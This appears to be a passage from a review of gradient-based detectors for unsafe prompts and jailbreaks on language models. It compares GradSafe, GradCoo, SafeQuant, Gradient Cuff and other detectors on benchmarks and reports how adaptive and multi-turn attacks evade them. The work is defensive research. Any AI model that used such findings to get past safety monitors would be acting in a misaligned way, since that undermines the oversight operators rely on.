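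Ganguly and colleagues also tested the methods on pairs of replies in which people had preferred one to the other, treating the preferred replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method did much better than guessing. They point out that this is an unusually hard test, because the "safe" replies contained a lot of profanity and some pairs differed by only a word. They conclude that T3 depends on a well-chosen set of safe examples, and suggest combining it with methods that reason about intent.

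T3's best results also depend on seeing many prompts at once. Recall and coverage compare a prompt with the others under test. In an experiment on four test sets, the version with all four measures missed at most 1.6% of harmful prompts, while precision and density alone missed 21% to 35%. (The full version's rates were lower here than in the main comparison, so the gap between the versions is more informative than the rates themselves.)

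A benchmark contains hundreds of similar harmful prompts. They are each other's nearest neighbours, so their neighbourhoods are small and contain few safe prompts. In real traffic, a lone harmful prompt's nearest neighbours would mostly be benign. Its neighbourhood would therefore be larger and would probably include safe reference prompts, which would make recall and coverage look normal. The benchmark thus gives these two measures an advantage similar to the one Dauncey and colleagues got from using batches of five images from the same source. For a monitor that judges one prompt at a time, the results for precision and density are the better guide.

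### Results that change with the task

Text OOD detection works well on some tasks and badly on others, even when harm is not at issue. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tested one method on a model that summarises BBC news articles and on another that translates English into French.

AP-OOD generalises the Mahalanobis distance. The usual version averages the hidden states of all the tokens in a text, which can hide an anomaly. Suppose normal texts have one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar text has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0). AP-OOD instead learns from normal texts which tokens to give more weight. A log-likelihood gradient is also a sum over tokens, so unusual contributions could cancel there too.

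AP-OOD had a mean FPR95 of 4.67% on summarisation when it used the input's hidden states. It missed none of the Reddit posts but 12.88% of the articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. On translation, the mean was 75.25% with input states and 70.37% with output states. With input states, the rate ranged from 21.85% for texts about information technology to 95.10% for one set of news articles.

The ranking of methods also changed. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own output, had a mean AUROC of 0.638 on summarisation, the lowest of the six methods that used the output. On translation it came third of six, with 0.723. Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that a sentence has relatively few good translations but an article has many good summaries, so uncertainty about a summary needn't mean that the article is unfamiliar. A single threshold for chat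 prompts would have to cover tasks ranging from arithmetic to fiction.

Hofmann and colleagues caution that results on particular datasets may not indicate a general ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. They add that it is unclear what counts as in-distribution for large language models, because these models are trained in several stages on different data.

### Distance from safe examples or closeness to unsafe ones

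An anomaly score measures how far an input is from benign inputs, while a similarity score measures how close it is to known unsafe ones, as GradSafe does with its reference gradient. Li and colleagues' one-dimensional example shows that the two scores fail differently. If the model's only parameter is the mean, correctly set to 0, the log-likelihood gradient for an input x is x, and its size serves as an anomaly score. A detector can compute a similarity score by multiplying this gradient by a stored average gradient from unsafe examples, which is 2 if those examples come from the distribution around 2.

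| New unsafe inputs | Anomaly score, AUROC | Similarity score, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2, like the stored examples | 0.855 | 0.921 |
| Around −2, unlike the stored examples | 0.855 | 0.079 |

The stored direction helps as long as new misuse resembles old misuse. When it doesn't, the similarity score ranks most unsafe inputs below benign ones, but the anomaly score is unaffected.

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a classifier they trained to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the third class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

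A similarity score can also raise false alarms on benign prompts that share a subject with the unsafe examples, such as a question about how to recognise phishing. An anomaly score may not flag that question if its phrasing is ordinary, but it will miss a plainly worded phishing request for the same reason. Combining the two scores could catch both encoded attacks and familiar harms, but it would also produce the false alarms of both.

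### A missing test

A direct test of the anomaly approach would score each prompt by the gradient norm or Fisher norm of its own likelihood, fit the detector only to benign prompts, and measure how well it detects misuse. None of the works cited here reports such a test. The test would need benign and harmful prompts of similar length, language and subject, and it should include the likelihood alone as a baseline to show whether the gradient improves detection.

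The closest work, *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026), uses gradients to predict whether a model answers a question correctly, incorrectly or not at all. It pairs each question with a fixed reply, "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and computes the gradient separately for each layer. It first averages the gradients over questions with each of the three outcomes. For a new question, it computes the cosine similarity between that question's gradients and these averages, layer by layer. This compares the gradients' directions and ignores their size. A small classifier then uses the similarities to predict the outcome.

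Grad Detect was tested on 11 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using four collections of factual questions. Its AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was between 0.78 and 0.86. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for the models' confidence and 0.69 to 0.77 for a probe of their hidden states. The gradients evidently carried information that confidence didn't. The comparison with the probe is less conclusive, because the probe used only the last layer while Grad Detect used all of them.

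Kamat and colleagues emphasise that using only the last five layers kept 98% to 99% of the full method's accuracy. But using only the first five kept 96% to 97%, so most of the useful information seems to be repeated throughout the network.

Grad Detect is a similarity score that needs labelled examples of each outcome, so it doesn't show whether a detector can work from benign prompts alone. It also predicts what the model knows, which has little to do with what the user intends. A model may harmlessly get a minor footballer's birthplace wrong, and it may know exactly how to write a convincing phishing email.

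## Tests on labelled prompts: comparing a prompt's gradient with known unsafe ones

GradSafe builds a detector from four example prompts, two unsafe and two safe. In 2024 it outperformed Llama Guard, a safety classifier that Meta had fine-tuned on about 10,000 prompts and replies. Three later detectors, GradCoo, SafeQuant and Gradient-Controlled Decoding, also compute the gradient of a fixed reply and look for a pattern common to unsafe prompts. Unlike anomaly scores, all four need examples of unsafe prompts.

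Their designers all used the same two test sets. The test half of ToxicChat has 5,083 prompts from real users, of which 366 are toxic. XSTest has 450 short prompts that researchers wrote to expose overcautious models. Of these, 200 are unsafe and 250 are safe, though many of the safe ones contain words that would sound dangerous in another context.

### How GradSafe works

The unsafe examples that Xie and colleagues chose ask for fake news about China and, by way of a jailbreak template, for a pornographic story. The safe ones ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets. The method has five steps:

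1. Pair each example with the reply "Sure", compute the loss on the pair, and run a backward pass to get the gradient of every weight matrix.
2. Cut each gradient matrix into its rows and also, separately, into its columns. In Llama-2-7B this gives about 2.5 million slices.
3. For each slice, average the two unsafe gradients. This average is the reference gradient.
4. Compare all four gradients with the reference, and keep the slice only if the unsafe prompts are on average much more similar to it than the safe ones.
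5. For a new prompt, compute the gradient for "Sure", compare each kept slice with its reference, and average the similarities. Flag the prompt if the average is above a threshold.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two gradients a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For example, if a slice contains only two weights and the unsafe prompts have gradients (3, 1) and (2, 2), the reference is their average, (2.5, 1.5). Their cosines with it are 0.976 and 0.970. If the safe prompts have gradients (−1, 0.5) and (1, −2), their cosines are −0.54 and −0.08. The average cosine is then 0.973 for the unsafe prompts and −0.307 for the safe ones, a gap of 1.28. GradSafe keeps slices with a gap above 1, so it keeps this one. A new prompt with the gradient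 (0.03, 0.01) would also have a cosine of 0.976, because cosine similarity ignores the gradient's length.

A cosine can't exceed 1, so a gap above 1 is possible only if the safe gradients point, on average, partly away from the reference. Some of the unsafe gradients' similarity to the reference is automatic, because the reference is their average. Even if the two were equal in length and at right angles, each would have a cosine of 0.71 with it. The selection therefore depends heavily on how the requests for a cake and a pet story happen to differ from the two unsafe requests.

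In Llama-2-7B, about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns passed the test, roughly 200,000 slices in total. With so many slices and so few examples, some must have passed for reasons unrelated to safety. But the selection improved detection. When Xie and colleagues skipped it and computed one cosine for the whole gradient, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633.

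### Why unsafe prompts might share a direction

Xie and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training, which teaches a chat model to refuse unsafe requests on many subjects. Making "Sure" a more likely response to these requests would mean undoing that training, and the weights responsible for refusing may be much the same for a bomb recipe as for a phishing email. The model wouldn't refuse a safe prompt, so the gradient for that prompt should depend more on what the model would otherwise have said.

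The output layer makes the idea concrete. When the target is "Sure", the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is "Sure" itself. Suppose a model has only three possible opening words:

| Prompt | Probability of "Sure", "Sorry", "Here" | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe A | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | (−0.95, 0.90, 0.05) |
| Unsafe B | 0.02, 0.95, 0.03 | (−0.98, 0.95, 0.03) |
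| Safe | 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 | (−0.50, 0.05, 0.45) |

The cosine between A and B is above 0.999, even if one is about bombs and the other about fraud. The cosine between A and the safe prompt is 0.61. In earlier layers the gradient also depends on hidden states, which vary with the subject, so the shared direction should be weaker there.

Two of Xie and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. On XSTest, GradSafe had an AUPRC of 0.936 with the chat version of Llama-2-7B but only 0.574 with the version that had no safety training. A random ranking would score about 0.44, the share of unsafe prompts. In the other experiment, replacing the reply "Sure" with "I'm sorry" lowered the AUPRC only slightly, to 0.914, but replacing it with the neutral "I" lowered it to 0.687.

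If the explanation is right, however, GradSafe may partly measure whether the model is going to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found this problem in detectors that use hidden states. Across 15 chat models, detectors that read the last position before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false alarm rate. But the detectors' advantage tracked each model's own decision to refuse, and some of it arose because a search for standard phrases had missed some refusals. GradSafe's loss depends on the prediction made at that same position, so a jailbreak that gets the model to answer might also lower the GradSafe score and escape detection.

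But GradSafe doesn't simply copy the model's decision to refuse. In *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi (2026) also counted refusals in ordinary replies to XSTest. Their precision and recall imply that the model refused 193 of the 200 unsafe prompts and 115 of the 250 safe ones. GradSafe flagged 190 of the unsafe prompts and 32 of the safe ones. It might still be tracking how close the model came to refusing, which a count of refusals doesn't measure. A good test would compare GradSafe with the probability that the reply begins with a refusal word, a baseline that Mishra and colleagues used for hidden states.

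### GradSafe's results

The table gives AUPRCs from Xie and colleagues, who used Llama-2-7B. The other detectors are the original Llama Guard and two commercial moderation services. The first row gives the share of prompts that are unsafe, which is the AUPRC expected from a random ranking.

| Detector | ToxicChat | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.072 | 0.444 |
| Perspective API | 0.487 | 0.713 |
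| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.779 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 |
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 |

GradSafe used a threshold of 0.25 on both sets. On ToxicChat, its precision was 0.753 and its recall 0.667, so it caught about 244 of the 366 toxic prompts and wrongly flagged about 80 of the 4,717 safe ones, a false positive rate of 1.7%. If only one prompt in 1,000 were unsafe, and the recall and false positive rate stayed the same, about 4% of its flags would be correct.

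On XSTest, the same threshold had a precision of 0.856 and a recall of 0.950, and it wrongly flagged 32 of the 250 safe prompts (12.8%). Asking GPT-4 whether each prompt was safe worked slightly better there, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.921, compared with 0.900 for GradSafe. On ToxicChat, GradSafe did better, with an F1 score of 0.707 compared with 0.604 for GPT-4.

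The results depend somewhat on which unsafe examples are used. Xie and colleagues repeated the XSTest experiment ten times, each time with two unsafe prompts drawn at random from a pool of ten. The mean AUPRC was 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042. With five unsafe prompts instead of two, the mean rose to 0.928 and the standard deviation halved. Changing the safe examples had little effect.

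When labelled data are available, a variant called GradSafe-Adapt can train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns how much weight to give the cosine for each slice. Trained on the other half of ToxicChat, it raised the AUPRC from 0.755 to 0.816. With a fifth of that data, it did about as well as a Llama Guard model fine-tuned on all of it. At the reported threshold, though, F1 rose only from 0.707 to 0.725. Recall rose to 0.872, but false alarms more than doubled to nearly 200, which lowered precision to 0.620.

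### GradCoo: similarity without signs

Two gradients can be large in the same places but have opposite signs, and a cosine then treats them as dissimilar. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, call this "directional bias". Their detector, GradCoo, uses the same four examples as GradSafe and the same reply, but it stores a safe reference as well as an unsafe one. It divides the gradient by model component, such as an attention head, and within each component it normalises the values by their standard deviation and removes their signs. The score for a component is

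(g · u) / (g · u + g · s)

where g is the new prompt's gradient, u the unsafe reference and s the safe one, all without signs. GradCoo averages this over the components.

Leaving out the normalisation, suppose the unsafe reference is (2, 1), the safe reference is (1, 2) and the new gradient is (−2, 1). The new gradient's cosine with the unsafe reference is −0.6, so GradSafe would count the two as very different. Dropping the signs changes the new gradient to (2, 1). Its dot products with the unsafe and safe references are then 5 and 4, so the score is 5/(5 + 4), or about 0.56, which leans towards unsafe.

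With Llama-2-7B, GradCoo reached an AUPRC of 0.789 on ToxicChat and 0.955 on XSTest, compared with 0.755 and 0.936 for GradSafe. On XSTest, it wrongly flagged nine fewer safe prompts than GradSafe but missed five more unsafe ones.

Yang and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of GradCoo to see what they contribute. On XSTest, the AUPRC fell from 0.955 to 0.575 when they kept the signs, to 0.571 when they skipped the normalisation, and to 0.585 when they did both. They conclude that dropping the signs and normalising are both essential. That is true for GradCoo, but the experiment doesn't show that signs are harmful in general, because GradSafe keeps them and scored 0.936. A likelier explanation is that GradCoo's formula stops making sense with signs, because the two products can then be negative or nearly cancel, and the ratio can take almost any value.

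The collapse without normalisation is harder to explain. If normalisation only divides each component by its standard deviation, it multiplies the ratio of the two products by a constant, which doesn't change how that component ranks prompts. But it can change how much each component contributes to the average, so without it a few components with extreme scales may have dominated.

GradCoo was less sensitive than GradSafe to the choice of examples, with a standard deviation below 0.01. It worked about equally well with six agreeable replies, from "Yes" to whole sentences, with AUPRCs between 0.940 and 0.960.

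Yang and colleagues also used other models to compare GradCoo on XSTest with asking the same model whether the prompt was safe. With Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma models of about seven billion parameters, GradCoo's F1 score was 11 to 33 percentage points higher. Among Qwen-2.5 models, the gain was 11.5 points at seven billion parameters and 14.3 at 14 billion, but small at three billion and below. Smaller models may not represent the difference between safe and unsafe requests clearly enough. Models with more than 14 billion parameters might do better still, but Yang and colleagues didn't test any.

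### SafeQuant: where the largest gradients are

*SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar and colleagues, 2025) discards even more of the gradient. It takes the gradient for "Sure" in the last five blocks of the network and, for each neuron, marks the 200 connections with the largest gradients as 1 and all others as 0. It then divides this very large table into 16 parts, summarises each part by 20 typical patterns, and feeds the result to a support vector machine, a standard classifier.

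The positions of the largest gradients carried useful information: SafeQuant had an F1 score of 0.85 on ToxicChat, but a version that picked connections at random and kept the values of their gradients had 0.76. GradSafe had 0.71, but it used only four labelled prompts, while SafeQuant learned from thousands. GradSafe-Adapt is a fairer comparison because it also trained on ToxicChat, and its score of 0.725 was still clearly lower than SafeQuant's.

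On XSTest, SafeQuant's F1 score was 0.85 and GradSafe's was 0.90. XSTest has no official training set, and Padakandla and colleagues describe it as having about 300 prompts instead of 450, so the two scores may have been measured on different prompts.

Two other tests, on Llama-3-8B, used more elaborate jailbreaks. WildJailbreak wraps a harmful request in persuasive language, and WordGame hides the harmful words by replacing them with innocent ones.

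| Detector | WildJailbreak, F1 | WordGame, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B alone | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| GradSafe | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| SafeQuant | 0.85 | 0.80 |

GradSafe caught only 35% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts and 14% of the WordGame ones. Llama-3 also did badly on both sets, which fits the suspicion that GradSafe's score reflects the model's own judgement. But the threshold may explain some of the misses, because Xie and colleagues chose it for Llama-2.

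SafeQuant had the advantage of training on 80% of each set and testing on the rest. To see whether it could handle unseen attacks, Padakandla and colleagues left one category of harm, such as malware or child abuse, out of training at a time and tested on that category. On WordGame, accuracy was 86% to 97%. But the training prompts used the same WordGame template, so only the subject of the attacks was new.

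Padakandla and colleagues also measured how each detector affected Llama-3's accuracy on MMLU, a set of academic exam questions. Accuracy was 54.1% with SafeQuant but only 42.6% with GradSafe, presumably because GradSafe blocked about a fifth of the questions that the model would have answered correctly. That false alarm rate is much higher than the 1.7% on ToxicChat, even though exam questions are not borderline requests.

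### Gradient-Controlled Decoding: a second anchor

Chiniya and colleagues call the fixed reply an anchor. They argue that because GradSafe uses a single anchor, small changes in threshold calibration can cause large changes in false alarms. Other results support this. The same threshold of 0.25 gave false positive rates of 1.7% and 12.8% on Xie and colleagues' two test sets, and *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) found that thresholds set on synthetic data did not transfer to real conversations.

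Gradient-Controlled Decoding (GCD) computes one gradient for "Sure" and another for "Sorry", and flags a prompt only if both are similar enough to the stored unsafe gradients. The detector uses ten unsafe and ten safe examples instead of two of each. When GCD flags a prompt, it forces the reply to begin with words such as "Sorry, I can't" and then lets the model continue. This guarantees only the opening words.

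The table gives approximate counts calculated from the published precision and recall of four detectors. The figures are for Llama-2-7B, except Llama Guard's, which are for a model fine-tuned from it.

| Detector | ToxicChat: toxic caught (of 366) | ToxicChat: safe flagged (of 4,717) | XSTest: unsafe caught (of 200) | XSTest: safe flagged (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 145 | 50 | 165 | 38 |
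| GradSafe | 244 | 80 | 190 | 32 |
| GradCoo | 285 | 114 | 185 | 23 |
| GCD | 266 | 129 | 182 | 15 |

Chiniya and colleagues report that GCD cut false positives by 52% compared with GradSafe. This roughly matches the result on XSTest, where false positives fell from 32 to 15 and recall dropped by four percentage points. On ToxicChat, false positives rose by more than half. GradCoo caught more toxic prompts there and flagged fewer safe ones.

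The ToxicChat result can't be due to the second anchor alone. Adding a condition can only reduce the number of flags if nothing else changes, but GCD flagged about 395 prompts, compared with about 324 for GradSafe. The thresholds or the larger set of examples must have made the difference. Chiniya and colleagues are also unclear about how they calibrated the thresholds. They write that they used the 20 examples, but they also describe choosing the best points on curves for the test sets, ToxicChat and XSTest. Tuning on the test prompts would make the results look better than an operator could expect in practice.

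GradSafe flagged "How do I whittle a knife?" but missed a version that added an intention to kill someone, while GCD flagged both. Both detectors also flagged a prompt from a user who wanted to ask a roommate to move out without hurting their feelings. Chiniya and colleagues suggest adding such prompts to the safe examples but don't test whether this works.

GCD has two different F1 scores on ToxicChat with Llama-2-7B: 0.699 in the main comparison and 0.826 in the comparison of models. The percentages in the second comparison are consistent with a sample of 500 prompts, 182 of them toxic, and precision is easier to achieve when toxic prompts are so common. Among the 318 safe prompts in that sample, GCD wrongly flagged about 12% with Llama-2-7B and 22% with Qwen3-8B. On XSTest, F1 was 0.917 with Llama-2-7B and between 0.828 and 0.910 with four newer models of up to eight billion parameters.

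Chiniya and colleagues present GCD as a defence against both jailbreaks and direct prompt injection, but they have no test set for direct injection. Their third test set, AdvBench, consists of 520 harmful requests, and GCD caught all but one. Because the set has no benign prompts, a detector that flagged everything would also have the reported precision of 100%. They leave injections hidden in documents or web pages to future work. The other three papers don't test injection either.

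### Current guard models on the same sets

GradSafe's main competitor was the 2023 version of Llama Guard, which has been followed by a variety of guard models. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, introduced ARBITER, which evaluates both a safe and an unsafe reading of a prompt before classifying it. They trained separate versions on different collections of prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduced LR-GUARD, a faster model that learned from ARBITER. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, compared many other guards on ToxicChat.

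The table gives F1 scores. WildGuardMix is a separate collection of training prompts.

| Detector | ToxicChat | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe, Llama-2-7B | 0.707 | 0.900 |
| GradSafe, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.910 |
| GradCoo, Llama-2-7B | 0.745 | 0.907 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.540 | 0.870 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.512 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 0.685 | – |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 0.827 | – |
| ARBITER, trained on WildGuardMix | 0.680 | 0.956 |
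| ARBITER, trained on ToxicChat | 0.823 | – |

The ToxicChat column allows only a rough comparison, because Liu and colleagues used 2,853 of the test prompts and Islam and colleagues used a later version of the labels. On XSTest, ARBITER and LR-GUARD (0.953) score clearly higher than GradSafe. LR-GUARD wrongly flagged 4.0% of the safe prompts, while GradSafe's precision and recall with Llama-3.1-8B imply that it wrongly flagged nearly 10%.

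GradSafe still compares well with some much newer models. It beats the two recent versions of Llama Guard on both sets. On ToxicChat it also did about as well as the version of ARBITER trained on WildGuardMix, though GradSafe used only four examples. Most guards that score above 0.8 on ToxicChat were trained on prompts from it, as was SafeQuant, which scored 0.85. The version of LR-GUARD trained on ToxicChat had a false positive rate of 1.4%, close to GradSafe's 1.7%, but it missed only 15% of toxic prompts, compared with 33% for GradSafe.

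Part of the variation reflects what each guard counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a separate label for controversial prompts. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), treating these prompts as safe instead of unsafe raised the 8B model's F1 score on ToxicChat from 0.689 to 0.828, because the people who labelled ToxicChat were relatively permissive. A difference of 0.1 between two detectors on ToxicChat may therefore be due more to what they count as unsafe than to how well they recognise harm.

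XSTest has only 200 unsafe prompts, so a recall of 0.95 has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The F1 scores of 0.900 for GradSafe, 0.907 for GradCoo and 0.917 for GCD are therefore too close to establish a ranking. Neither XSTest nor ToxicChat is a good test of jailbreak detection. XSTest's prompts are short and direct, and Liu and colleagues found only 89 adversarial prompts in their ToxicChat sample.

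A comparison with detectors that need less computation and are given the same examples would better show how useful gradients are. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked harmful prompts better than the original version of Latent Guard, a hidden-state detector, in all 15 models. The main comparisons in the four gradient papers include neither a word-based classifier nor a hidden-state probe trained on the same prompts. They show that gradients contain information about harm, but not that this information is missing from the text or from a forward pass.

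## Gradient norms of refusal, and tests against attackers who adapt

GradSafe and its successors compare a prompt's gradient with stored examples of unsafe prompts. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) flags a prompt when an estimated gradient is unusually large, without stored examples, so it is the closest of the detectors built for language models to a plain gradient-norm score. However, it takes the gradient with respect to the prompt's embedding, not the model's parameters. This gradient measures how easily a change to the input would change the model's decision to refuse.

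### Refusal loss and its gradient

A chat model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Hu and colleagues define the refusal loss of a prompt as the chance that the model doesn't refuse. They estimate it by sampling N replies and searching each one for phrases such as "Sorry" or "I cannot":

f(x) = 1 − (number of replies containing a refusal phrase) / N

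If three of ten replies refuse, the refusal loss is 0.7.

Backpropagation can't differentiate this estimate, because a reply either contains a refusal phrase or doesn't. Hu and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient by experiment. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B). The detector draws a random vector u of the same length, multiplies it by a small constant μ, adds the result to every token's embedding, and samples N new replies. Repeating this for P random vectors gives

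g(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ × [f(x shifted by μuᵢ) − f(x)] / μ

Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles to each other and nearly equal in length. If Δᵢ is the change in refusal loss after the i-th shift, the norm of g is therefore roughly proportional to

√(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δ_P²)

In other words, the norm measures how much the refusal rate changes when the detector adds noise to the prompt.

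With Hu and colleagues' settings (μ = 0.02 and N = P = 10), the gradient norm can't go much above 1,012 if the sum is divided by P, and the published norms fit that version of the formula. On Llama-2, the median for one type of jailbreak was 1,013, close to that limit. For at least half of those prompts, every shift seems to have moved the refusal loss from one extreme to the other. A gradient normally describes the effect of a tiny change, so the norm here is closer to a test of whether noise flips the model's decision.

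Gradient Cuff uses the two quantities in turn:

1. Sample N replies to the prompt and reject it if f(x) is below 0.5, which means that more than half of the replies were refusals.
2. Otherwise, estimate g(x) and reject the prompt if its norm is above a threshold t.

The operator sets t using benign prompts so that the two steps together reject no more than a chosen share of them. The first step takes N model calls and the second takes another N × P, for a total of N(P + 1), or 110 when N and P are both 10. A prompt that fails the first step needs only 10 calls, but nearly every benign prompt needs all 110.

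### What the gradient step adds

Hu and colleagues disguised 100 harmful requests using six types of jailbreak, including translation, Base64 encoding and automated rewriting. They tested the detector on Llama-2-7B and on Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama-2. They measured false positive rates on 100 benign prompts that people had typed into a public chatbot site.

| Version | Llama-2, detected | Llama-2, false positives | Vicuna, detected | Vicuna, false positives |
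|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Both steps, 1% target | 79.7% | 1.2% | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Both steps, 5% target | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

With the 1% target, the gradient step raised average detection on Vicuna by 24 percentage points and hardly changed the false positive rate. Detection on Vicuna ranged from 49.2% for one rewriting method to 100% for Base64.

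These detection rates also include prompts that passed both steps but that the model then refused. Vicuna refused 23.3% of the attacks without any defence, so not all of the 74.3% is due to Gradient Cuff. Llama Guard 2 had a slightly higher rate on Vicuna (77.3%) and a lower one on Llama-2 (76.0%), with 4% false positives on both.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that a prompt that gets past a filter still has to elicit something harmful. When GPT-4 judged the replies, Gradient Cuff reduced the share of successful attacks on Vicuna from 46.4% without a defence to 13.0%, and on Llama-2 from 16.2% to 2.8%. Such figures depend on the judge. In the tests for *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the main grading model refused to grade 240 of 8,003 replies, and a second model found that 167 of those were successful attacks. Counting the ungraded replies as failed attacks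 would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

### Re-tests on newer models

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 guardrail configurations on Llama-3-8B. On average across nine types of attack, 27% of attacks got past Gradient Cuff and 64% got past GradSafe. But Gradient Cuff also flagged 8.3% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, more than any other guardrail in the study.

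A later test on the same model found many more false alarms. *SelfGrader* (Zikai Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gradient Cuff flagged 24% of AlpacaEval, 15% of a set of maths problems and 51% of a set of programming tasks. Neither paper explains the gap between 8.3% and 24%, but a different threshold could have caused it.

On Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, Gradient Cuff flagged no prompts, benign or malicious. The model resisted nearly every attack, so the first step should have caught many of them if the model was refusing in the expected words. The phrase search probably didn't recognise this model's refusals. The estimated refusal loss would then be 1 for every prompt, with or without noise, and the gradient would be zero. An operator would need to check both the phrase list and the threshold each time the model changed.

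### Attackers who know about Gradient Cuff

The attacks so far were mostly designed to fool the model, not the detector. Hu and colleagues also adapted three of their six attacks to Gradient Cuff. The table shows the share of attacks stopped, with the 5% target.

| Attack | Llama-2, original | Llama-2, adapted | Vicuna, original | Vicuna, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 77.0% | 77.8% | 69.4% | 35.6% |
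| TAP | 95.0% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| GCG | 98.8% | 98.6% | 89.2% | 88.0% |

Most of the results changed little, but adapting PAIR halved the detection rate on Vicuna. The adapted GCG attack reduced the gradient norm, but not by enough to bring it below the threshold. On Vicuna the median norm fell from 876 to 636, while the threshold was 131.

These results are encouraging, but the detector's designers also designed the attacks, and a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. Wang and colleagues provide some independent evidence, using attacks that revise their prompts in response to the guarded system. The strongest attack, which works over several turns of conversation, got past Gradient Cuff 71% of the time and past GradSafe 99% of the time. It obtained a harmful answer 64% of the time against Gradient Cuff and 95% of the time against GradSafe, compared with 91% when there was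 no guardrail. Gradient Cuff did best of all the guardrails, since the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time against every other one.

### Harmless prompts that look malicious

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Hangtao Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested earlier detectors on harmless prompts that look malicious and on attacks aimed at the detector, and introduced their own detector, MTK. At each layer of the model, MTK ranks a set of benign and malicious reference prompts by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's, and records how high the nearest benign ones rank. It flags a prompt if these ranks change unusually from layer to layer.

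For the first test, they set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary instructions from Dolly. They then measured false alarms on prompts from OR-Bench, which sound dangerous but are harmless. The last two columns show the results after they added such prompts, labelled as benign, to each detector's training data.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms, Dolly | False alarms, OR-Bench | Jailbreaks caught, retrained | False alarms, OR-Bench, retrained |
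|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | 90% | 5% | 12% | 85% | 8% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 4% | 9% | 67% | 8% |
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 4% | 3% | 41% | 1% |
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% | 99% | 26% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% | 81% | 2% |
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% | – | – |

(HSF, HiddenDetect and SaP use hidden states. SelfDefend asks another language model about the prompt, and SmoothLLM compares the replies to several scrambled copies of it.)

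False alarms more than doubled for both gradient detectors. The increase was moderate compared with SelfDefend's, but two of the hidden-state detectors and SmoothLLM had lower false-alarm rates. MTK has no retrained figures because its reference set already included 200 OR-Bench prompts, so the last two columns are the fairer comparison. The test also left out any OR-Bench prompt that the model refused, which probably helped every detector that relies on the model's judgement.

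The result for Gradient Cuff is hard to reconcile with another in the same paper. A detector that catches 90% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate must have an AUROC of at least 0.855, but Hangtao Zhang and colleagues report only 0.570 for Gradient Cuff against the same type of attack on Llama-2. That test used different benign prompts, and the AUROC may also have been computed from the gradient norm alone, without the first step.

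### Attacks aimed at the detector

In the second test, the attacker had the model's weights and full knowledge of the detector. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector caught, and the share that both escaped detection and worked on the model.

| Detector | Llama-2, caught | Llama-2, escaped and worked | Vicuna, caught | Vicuna, escaped and worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
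| HSF | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| MTK | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

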